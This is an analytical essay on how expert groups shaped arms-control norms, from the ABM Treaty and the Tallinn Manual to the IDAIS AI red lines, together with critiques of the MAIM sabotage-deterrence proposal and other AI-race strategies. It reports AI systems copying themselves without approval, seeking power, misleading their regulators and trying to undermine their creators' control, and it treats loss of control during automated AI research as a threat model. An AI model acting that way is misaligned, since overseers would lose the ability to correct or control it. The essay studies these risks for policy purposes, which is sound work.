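At the 1964 meeting of the Pugwash conferences, which had begun in 1957, Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against ballistic missiles could make nuclear war more likely. The meeting was held in Udaipur, India. A country might be tempted to attack first if it could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left to retaliate with. Expecting this, the rival would build more missiles to get through the defences. Since an extra warhead cost less than the interceptors needed to stop it, both countries would end up with more weapons without being any safer.

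Soviet participants found this hard to accept. Their country had lost more than 20 million people in a war that began for them with a surprise attack, and shooting down a missile seemed clearly better than avenging it. Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who attended Pugwash meetings, defended missile defence in print that year. Soviet Premier Kosygin made the same case at a London press conference in February 1967, and rejected limits on missile defence again when he met Johnson and McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June.

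A year later, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive weapons. Talks opened in November 1969. In May 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each two defended sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each site.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) attributes much of this change to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of cause and effect and want governments to act on it. He describes this community as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. No one had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so leaders depended on experts' theories and models. In Adler's account, American strategists and scientists first won acceptance for arms control at home, and their ideas then spread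 to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. The joint meetings therefore mostly carried an American idea to Moscow.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how the argument spread within the Soviet Union. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, heard it repeatedly at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty helped set up in 1964. Men like him had access to the leadership that few Soviet citizens had. Evangelista argues that a centralised state gives outsiders few ways to influence policy, but that an idea can become policy quickly once it reaches the top.

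Cost and technology could instead explain why Soviet leaders came to want a limit on missile defences. The defences around Moscow were expensive, and their builders had no good way to stop missiles that carried several warheads or decoys. In September 1967, McNamara announced that the United States would build a light missile defence of its own, ostensibly against China. Soviet leaders now had to expect a race against a richer country with better radars and computers, which gave them reason to want a limit even without the Pugwash meetings. Gromyko's announcement came nine months after McNamara's.

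The argument for limiting missile defences also came from inside the Soviet Union. In July 1967, Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who was not part of the Pugwash circle, wrote to the party leadership urging it to accept the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defences. The leadership would not let him publish his case. In the United States, people living near the planned sites protested, and in 1969 a reduced programme survived the Senate by one vote. President Nixon therefore had domestic reasons to accept a limit.

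Fear of an American lead explains when Moscow changed its mind better than it explains why the two governments then gave the scientists' reason for the limit. In the treaty's preamble, they declared that restricting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war, the opposite of what Kosygin had maintained in London. Governments do give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, but several years of joint meetings had given Soviet officials this reason in terms the American negotiators already used, which probably made agreement quicker. Without the meetings there might still have been a treaty, though perhaps a looser one.

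The treaty puts the proposal at level 4 on the adoption scale. It also strengthened each country's threat to retaliate, though the scientists did not have to make anyone's resolve believable. Both countries already had the missiles, and leaving their cities exposed made it harder for either to hope to escape retaliation. Adler and Haas (1992) wrote in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts have helped to create. The United States stopped doing so in 2002, when it withdrew from the treaty to build new defences. Many of the scientists who had argued for the treaty objected, but they did not change the decision.

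### The Tallinn Manual

States say little in public about which cyber operations they consider illegal, so a group of lawyers tried to write the rules down. A NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, Estonia, invited the group, and Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College directed it. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) covered cyber warfare. The lawyers who wrote it came from Western countries, and Russian officials complained that it made cyber war look legitimate. The second edition (2017) also covered peacetime operations. Schmitt's group for that edition included lawyers from China, Belarus and Thailand, and the Dutch government invited states to comment on drafts.

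According to Just Security, the experts also sent sections to more than 50 reviewers from every continent. The experts adopted a rule only if all of them agreed that it restated existing law, so they drafted the rules broadly and put their disagreements in a commentary. The experts behind the first edition agreed that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force. They disagreed on whether it was an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to strike back in self-defence. A deterrence regime would need to settle cases like this, because a state considering sabotage wants to know what its victim may do in return.

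Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf*, compared the Tallinn Manual's rules with what states did in eleven cyber operations that took place after the first edition appeared. They could not tell whether states were ready to accept the rules, and found that some states wanted legal certainty more than others. They thought governments might view the rules more favourably as the need to respond jointly to attacks grew.

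A government may have little need for such a rule book, as the American response to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows. President Obama blamed North Korea, called the attack vandalism rather than an act of war, and imposed sanctions, all without having to say which rule of international law North Korea had broken. Governments that run cyber operations themselves have another reason not to cite international law, because a rule they invoke against a rival would also apply to them.

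Since then, several governments have taken positions on the manual. Under its rule on sovereignty, a cyber operation that violates another state's sovereignty is illegal in itself, even if it involves no force or coercion. In May 2018, the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected that view. The Dutch government endorsed the rule by name the following year. Britain and the Netherlands are close allies, and they used the same text to define their disagreement. This supports the claim in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* that the Tallinn process drove states to consider the rules and keep developing them.

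The Dutch endorsement puts the manual at level 3. NATO's own threat remained vaguer than the manual. At the 2014 Wales summit, its leaders declared that a cyber attack could trigger collective defence, but that they would decide case by case. They did not adopt the manual's criteria, which would have made it clearer to an adversary which attacks could bring a collective response.

### Red lines for AI

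Chinese and Western experts have issued five joint statements through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The non-profit Safe AI Forum now runs the meetings.

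At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. The text, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would forbid any AI system to do the following:

- copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
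- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines

The ban on systems copying themselves without permission comes closest to Schelling's rule of "no gas". Two governments could each guess it without conferring, and a system has either broken it or it hasn't. The other lines use words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently". Every signatory could accept these words, but two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a particular system had crossed the line. The signatories knew they needed ways to measure this, and asked researchers to develop them before any system came close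 to crossing the lines.

The statements have changed since 2023 in what they ask of states.

| Dialogue | Main request | Proposed means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Red lines for AI systems | Shutdown of any system that crosses one |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The five red lines, with registration of large models and training runs | Access to global markets only for countries whose rules pass an international audit |
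| Venice, September 2024 | Proof from developers, before they deploy a system, that it will not cross the lines | Verification, with penalties such as loss of market access |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that other countries can verify | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Capability thresholds in a legal compact that trigger testing and delay release |

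Each government can shut down a system within its own borders, but closing markets to another country is a threat between states, and the sabotage game applies to it. China or the United States would lose a great deal by excluding the other from trade in AI, and might prefer to overlook a violation. The signatories in Beijing proposed this penalty, but none of them could show that a government would impose it.

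In London the participants addressed a threat to both governments from third parties, predicting that criminals and other non-state actors with few resources would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. They called on states to recognise a common threat and said that the United States and China have a particular responsibility for coordination (English text below the Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). This is an easier request than the one in Beijing. Neither government wants terrorists to shut down its hospitals, so each has reason to act even without much trust in the other.

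Several signatories had ties to governments. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former Chinese vice foreign minister. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories in Venice included the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute and a senior official of the country's technology regulator. Two employees of a research academy under China's industry ministry signed in Shanghai. The participants in Beijing and Shanghai also presented their texts to senior Chinese officials.

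A foreign reader may learn more from these names than from the arguments. An American professor can sign a declaration without asking anyone, so his signature is weak evidence of Washington's views. A Chinese scientist at a state institute would probably not sign a text on national security that Beijing opposed. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing seriously wants limits, and that it would let its scientists sign 60 per cent of the time if it did and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. Because the signatures are three times as likely if Beijing is serious, they should raise the official's estimate to 56 per cent. But Beijing might also allow the signatures because limits would slow the Americans, who are ahead, or because it loses nothing by doing so, and the official would then learn little from them.

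The official response is easier to document than its cause. The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the Beijing statement, but they had an interest in describing the meeting favourably. The ITU, a United Nations agency, cited the Oxford and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. More significantly, 27 governments and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to work out shared thresholds for unacceptable risk, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Their ministers named among the severe risks a system that replicates "without explicit human approval or permission".

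That phrase is close to the one the scientists had signed ten weeks earlier, which supports a grade of level 3. But researchers who test AI systems, some of them in government institutes, were already using similar language about replication, and the ministers may have taken it from them. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministerial statement, so the closest official wording came from governments that the Beijing dialogue had been less concerned with reaching.

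Chinese officials have expressed similar ideas themselves. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, includes a warning by TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, about models that disobey or deceive. It also quotes Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. On human control, at least, the Chinese scientists were not bringing their government a new idea. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to halt AI systems at critical moments.

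Governments have also given the scientists official roles. Singapore organised a second international exchange on AI safety research in May 2026, and some founders of IDAIS sat on the steering committee of the resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). Bengio co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which, Rudaw reported, found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. These roles have given the scientists a recognised platform, but neither body is responsible for enforcing a red line.

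In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and ministers, supported a broader appeal for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, the letter suggested that scientists publish verification standards and that states eventually negotiate a binding treaty. By early October 2026, states had not concluded such an agreement.

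### Human control over nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). This is one of the simplest limits proposed for military AI, and unofficial experts had discussed such limits for years. A group convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, whose leading figures were Fu Ying and the retired American general John Allen, had been meeting on AI and national security since 2019.

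The clearest published forerunner, however, came from an all-American body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired. In March 2021, it urged the United States to affirm that only human beings could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment in 2022. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China did so in Lima six months later.

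This sequence shows how the line passed through American policy and into a request to China. The unofficial groups may still have helped, since their Chinese members could have explained to their own officials why the Americans wanted the line and that it was not a trap. Because the groups' discussions were private, an outsider can establish that Chinese experts knew the argument but not that it influenced Xi's advisers. Better evidence would be a memoir or document in which a Chinese official attributed the decision to something a participant had told him. A draft from one of the groups would also help if it contained wording that later appeared in the leaders' statement and in no earlier American document.

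Timing alone is poor evidence of influence, because unofficial groups arrange their visits around official ones. In April 2026, a delegation from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI, shortly before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. According to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported during the visit that AI would be on the leaders' agenda. The delegates may have influenced what officials said about AI, but the officials had already decided to discuss it.

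The 2024 statement reached level 4 because it was a joint commitment by two leaders. The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting in September 2026 extended the idea by affirming that AI must stay under human control. The rule was easy to accept because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever their rival does, so each could follow it without knowing whether the other would. The temptation to break it comes from fear of a surprise attack that kills the leadership. In the 1980s, that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system designed to pass launch orders to surviving missiles if its commanders were dead, although officers in a bunker still had a part in the decision.

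Neither government can inspect the other's launch procedures, so the statement offers little protection against a rival that automates them in secret. War on the Rocks groups the later dialogue between the two countries with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without enforcement or verification. Such measures seldom deter aggression, but they set an expectation, so an open departure from it gives early warning.

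### Why joint groups seldom propose threats

None of these groups asked one member's government to threaten another's with attack. A Soviet scientist could tell his superiors that both countries would be safer without missile defences, but he could not have signed a paper that urged Washington to threaten Moscow. Because every member must sign, the groups leave out such threats first, and their proposals deal instead with restraints that bind both sides or dangers that come from a third party.

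A threat that applies equally to all states might survive joint drafting. In their 2025 proposal, MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues described sabotage as something any state could do to any rival that sought dominance, and a joint group could in principle consider the same wording. Four months after publishing MAIM, Hendrycks signed the Shanghai statement alongside Fu Ying and Yao. The signatories warned that some AI systems already tried to undermine their creators' control, and called for verifiable red lines and stricter testing. According to the IDAIS summary, they did not ask any state to sabotage another's datacenters.

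Even if they had, a Chinese signature under such a clause would show only that some Chinese experts thought the arrangement stable. It might persuade an American official that Beijing understood the proposal, which would be useful because a state must know what its rival treats as a violation. But professors at Tsinghua cannot order the People's Liberation Army to attack an American datacenter and risk retaliation, so their signatures would not show whether it would do so.

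## The AI deterrence proposals of 2024 to 2026

Unlike the joint groups' proposals, the best-known American proposals on AI rivalry did not need a rival's signature. The four compared below appeared between June 2024 and August 2026, and all deal with the fear that one country will gain a decisive lead. Only *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that introduced MAIM, sets out a full deterrence regime.

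### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. If that state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, including its rivals. If it keeps control, it may soon have weapons that its rivals cannot counter, perhaps including a way to disable their nuclear forces. The three expect rivals to sabotage the project rather than wait, since either outcome would put them in grave danger. They also think sabotage would be fairly easy, because leading projects depend on huge datacenters and on laboratories with poor security. They conclude that a government that foresees this will not bid for dominance, because it would expect to lose the project.

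The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first, against a project that has not yet hurt anyone.

The three most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They envision a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation. A country only months ahead might use such a fleet to gain a lead its rivals could not close. People would also be most likely to lose control at this stage, because human oversight would be minimal while the systems designed their successors.

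The response would follow an escalation ladder with five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacenters, and broader hostilities. The lower rungs let a state show that it objects while the other side can still stop. Both sides need to know the ladder in advance, or the target might mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

### Whether recognising the situation is enough

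The three argue that MAIM needs no long negotiation because "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". They write in the paper's abstract that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In their shorter TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict only that MAIM will become the default. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were recommending it as the best option available.

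To maintain the regime, the paper also recommends that states explain their escalation ladders to one another, keep their ability to spy on and sabotage rival projects, build datacenters far from cities, and eventually allow inspections. This doesn't strictly conflict with the claim that the regime arises by default, since an arrangement can arise that way and still need upkeep. But a government that realises its datacenters are exposed may prefer to hide, scatter or fortify them.

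Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether the three were describing how states will behave or recommending how they should. One defender of the paper conceded in a comment on their article that this could have been clearer. The defender took the paper to be describing large AI projects as now open to sabotage and recommending that states keep them that way, perhaps by agreeing to centralise their computing power and not to harden it.

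On that reading, recognition alone is not enough to sustain deterrence. Washington and Moscow knew by the late 1960s that their cities were vulnerable, but they still needed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to keep them that way.

The three also require that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge. By publishing, they can put the same argument in front of officials in both capitals, but they can't establish readiness, which depends on what a government's forces can do and what its leaders would order. In the *TIME* essay, they leave this task to Washington, which "must make clear" how it would treat a rival's destabilising project. So by their own account, a government must demonstrate its readiness before other states can recognise it.

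A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post about the paper, complained that it kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable, which seemed to the commenter like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. Creating such a prophecy is a sensible way to choose between arrangements, but it works less well for a threat, because even if Chinese leaders became convinced that everyone expected them to sabotage an American datacenter, they would still have to weigh the American response.

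Wildeford and Delaney reduce the argument to four steps, all of which have to hold: superintelligence leads to world domination; China would rather risk war than be dominated; the United States would rather slow down than fight China; and the result is a stable peace with limited AI development. In a later IAPS review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also divides the case into premises and gives the first about a 70 per cent chance. Delaney expects China's awareness of the stakes to grow, but doubts that its establishment will readily accept speculation about decisive advantages. If each of four steps had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 24 per cent chance of holding.

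### Would a state go through with it?

Within weeks of the paper, RAND published the first detailed critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence because it only preserves a balance.

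Which side looks like the aggressor depends on what governments regard as normal. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training AI is now legitimate, while firing missiles at datacenters is unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But strategists came to accept MAD after Hiroshima and both superpowers' hydrogen bomb tests. Governments have seen no comparable demonstration of what superintelligence could do.

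The RAND critics also feared that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that critics unfairly blame MAIM for it. The fear would exist without the doctrine, but telling governments to prepare for sabotage might make them quicker to act on it. Mazarr repeats the RAND group's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja think that explicit ladders and inspections would slow governments down. Both effects are plausible, and neither side offers a case in which a government adopted such a doctrine against a nuclear rival.

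Retaliation is the most serious obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks, and a retaliatory force that survives a first strike. They judge that four are missing from MAIM and the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for MAIM. They argue that a state would sabotage a project because it posed a threat, not in response to an attack, so the state would need neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who attacked it.

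That answers part of the list, but Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the target's threat of retaliation could deter the saboteur. They note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In that case they would be the unwilling defender in the sabotage game, and the reply does not show that states would be willing to carry out sabotage.

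Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible. Secrecy would protect the saboteur from retaliation. But in the same reply they say that a state can use early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. If the target doesn't know who damaged its project, or takes the damage for an accident, it learns nothing about which line it crossed. A state that makes itself known sends a clear signal but exposes itself to retaliation.

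Their example of preemption is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The American record with China is less encouraging for MAIM. In 1963 and 1964, officials under Kennedy and Johnson studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including by force. They let the programme go ahead, even though China's government was hostile and could not yet have struck back at American cities.

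Wildeford and Delaney, and later others, doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals, that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks, and that Chinese analysts must be as alert as American ones. This is good evidence that the means would exist, but weaker evidence that leaders would accept an analyst's forecast and risk a war over it. Mazarr observes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in MAIM's terms so far. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese officials, by most accounts, see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model.

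The two camps also disagree about whether sabotage could succeed. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier development depends on a few exposed facilities and a fragile supply chain. Mazarr is considering a country's whole AI industry, while for Hendrycks and Khoja sabotage need only stop the few projects capable of a recursion. Their claim is more relevant while those projects stay concentrated, though their critics think that may not last long.

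### A line that both sides can see

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing the red line, and the defender must be able to monitor that line and communicate it. The defender must also be able and willing to respond. The harm from the response must outweigh the gain from the act, and the other side must care about both. Abecassis finds the red line the weakest part, because once AI systems were doing all the research, the defender would have very little time to notice and respond.

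Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that proved wrong, states could use MAIM's inspections to enforce earlier lines. But Abecassis had already objected that the argument for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a state the leverage to demand inspections, yet without inspections the state can't tell when to carry out the threat. The reply is that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into verification. Whether it can depends on how much spies can see at the start.

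A recursion may also have no clear beginning. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could always claim that people were still in charge. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step is too small to justify a response. Abecassis would move the line back to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of computing power in datacenters, both of which are easier to monitor. The drawback, in Schelling's terms, is that this moves from deterrence to compellence. A threat against fully automated research requires each government not to begin something, while a threat against large datacenters requires both governments to visibly halt what their companies are openly doing.

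Hendrycks and Khoja's broader defence is that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts also enforce laws that contain inexact words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, is too vague to work as a threshold, and expect continuing talks to make other thresholds more precise.

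These comparisons are of limited help. If an attack blacked out half a country, everyone would know that something had happened and could argue afterwards about whether it was bad enough, but a recursion might leave no visible sign outside the datacenter. A court hears evidence from both sides before it decides what was reasonable, while a state that suspected a recursion would be judge in its own case. Vagueness also gives up the advantage that an outside author is best placed to supply, because two governments can converge only on a line that both can name. Without one, they can share the knowledge that some threat exists and still not know where the other draws the line.

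In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and datacenters are poor guides to AI progress because new algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American rivals. Spies may also be too slow to report breakthroughs from laboratories spread over many sites. Spying may itself provoke the other side, because an agent who can observe a project can usually steal from it.

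Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival has started a recursion, and that a state's intelligence service would detect a real recursion 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. Only about 32 per cent of alarms would then be correct. A state that sabotaged on every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times in three, and the rival's leaders would learn that holding back did not keep them safe. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be correct.

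Arnold also worries about a missed recursion, because the state that misses it may never get another chance. Each side is therefore inclined to act on thin evidence and knows that the other feels the same pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that poor visibility threatens any race, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections to improve it. On these numbers, they are right that inspections would be valuable, but the regime would be dangerous before the inspectors arrived, and the paper describes it as already working at that stage.

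### What the threat would cost the target

A threat might be too weak to deter a state even if everyone believed it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues' argument that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well take the risk and race. Abecassis adds that sabotage would probably delay a project, not end it. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. He admits the sample was limited.

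Suppose, using invented values, that superintelligence is worth 10 to the state that gets it first, holding back is worth 0, and a state whose project is sabotaged loses the 1 it invested. Racing is worthwhile unless sabotage would succeed more than 91 per cent of the time. If the saboteur also attacked things unrelated to AI, raising the loss to 6, a success rate above 63 per cent would be enough to deter racing. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would drift from only stopping projects towards punishing states more widely, with a greater risk of war.

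Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping development. They argue that tying the threat to the riskiest methods would push rivals towards safer ones, and that a rival that fortified its project would have to divert money from research and would reveal its intentions. The calculation supports the first point. If the state could develop AI by a slower and better supervised route worth 5, sabotage would need to succeed only about 45 per cent of the time to make a recursion the worse choice. But the state has to believe that nobody will attack the slower route, so those making the threat must also credibly promise to leave that route alone.

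### The critics' alternatives

Several critics proposed arrangements of their own. In *Promoting Stability*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would hand one country total power. He recommends a "Resilient Equilibrium," in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and make its AI industry and wider society hard to damage. He acknowledges that such promises would not be enough on their own, because the two countries trust each other so little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, similarly hope to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

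Mazarr's scheme contradicts MAIM on whether datacenters should be easy or hard to attack. In Mazarr's scheme, a state that disperses and fortifies its datacenters makes war less likely, because its rival can gain nothing by striking. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a rival that hardens its projects and refuses transparency after warnings gives "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. If Washington followed Mazarr while Beijing believed in MAIM, the United States would fortify its datacenters to reassure China, and China would treat the fortification as grounds for sabotage. In the red-line game, both states get nothing when they follow different limits, but here the mismatch could start the conflict that both proposals were meant to prevent.

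Wildeford and Delaney mention a third possibility, though they call it risky. The United States could refuse to be deterred, threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, and hide its AI progress. This would preserve its chance of winning the AI race. Before MAIM appeared, others had recommended trying to win that race.

### Two proposals to win the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and that automated research would then produce superintelligence within a few years at most. He expected the American government to take over the project to build it, and wanted the government to guard the project's secrets better and win the race together with allied democracies. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he thought it should offer China a deal. China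 would abandon its own project and accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that America would not interfere in its affairs.

Aschenbrenner saw the offer partly as a way to avoid a last-ditch attempt to sabotage the Western project. The MAIM proposal addresses the same danger, but it predicts that a state which knew it had lost would attack, while Aschenbrenner thought it would bargain. If he is right, his plan gives China's leaders a reason to accept defeat, provided they believe an American promise that nobody could enforce once the United States had superintelligence. If they don't believe it, their last chance to act is before the deal, and a clearer American lead makes them more tempted to take it.

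In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's leading recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and give their supplies the highest defence priority. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, so the commission's text has more official weight than Aschenbrenner's, though the commission commands no forces either.

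The commission proposed no limit for either side and asked nothing of China. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which relied on secrecy, this one would begin with a public vote. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang criticise the idea because it assumes that rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or the risk of a fatal accident, without trying to prevent either. Their objection is worth taking seriously even if one doubts MAIM, because a government that announces its intention to dominate gives its rivals good reason to suspect the worst.

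### Preparing to intervene

The newest of the four proposals is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, rather than predicting whether it will arrive. He asks how each country might gain or lose power from it, for example through economic growth, new military capabilities, influence over information, loss of control, or political upheaval.

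He rejects MAIM's starting point, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might prove unworkable. He also warns that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, which would blur the phases into which he divides the competition. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. If that is correct, the 2025 MAIM paper was wrong to treat both superpowers as if they already saw the race in the same way.

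Stokes recommends that Washington open channels with China, make sure that AGI is on the agenda, and develop a way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. He also recommends that it prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. The recommendation closest to deterrence is that Washington rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes does not propose a red line himself, and the rehearsal is meant to show officials at what point they might act and by what means.

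Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's discussion of what a "laggard state" might do. One option is sabotage, and Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his description of missiles and bombs as the "most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney, however, feared that cyberattacks could bring a nuclear response. These two American assessments of cyberattacks differ so widely that a Chinese reader could not learn from them how Washington would treat an attack on its own datacenters.

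These headlines presented an exercise to study intervention as a call to consider or carry out bombing. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, went further. It called the report highly inflammatory, stressed how close its author and publisher were to official Washington, and warned that some of its ideas could later become policy. The newspaper has its own reasons to make an American think tank sound menacing. Even so, its warning left out the channels for talks that Stokes wanted, which shows that a text can become widely known in the rival capital while its actual recommendation does not.

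### Whether one focal point can emerge

The table sets the four proposals beside two alternatives from MAIM's critics.

| Proposal | Red line | Who must act | Convergence or threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | None for the United States; China gives up its project at the end | The US government and its allies | A race first, then a deal from a position of strength |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | None | Congress and American companies | Neither; a race |
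| MAIM, 2025 | Fully autonomous AI research, with room for ambiguity | All major powers, mainly the United States and China | Both: convergence on a threat of sabotage |
| CNAS, 2026 | None yet; an exercise would test when to intervene | The US government | Preparation for a possible threat, alongside talks |
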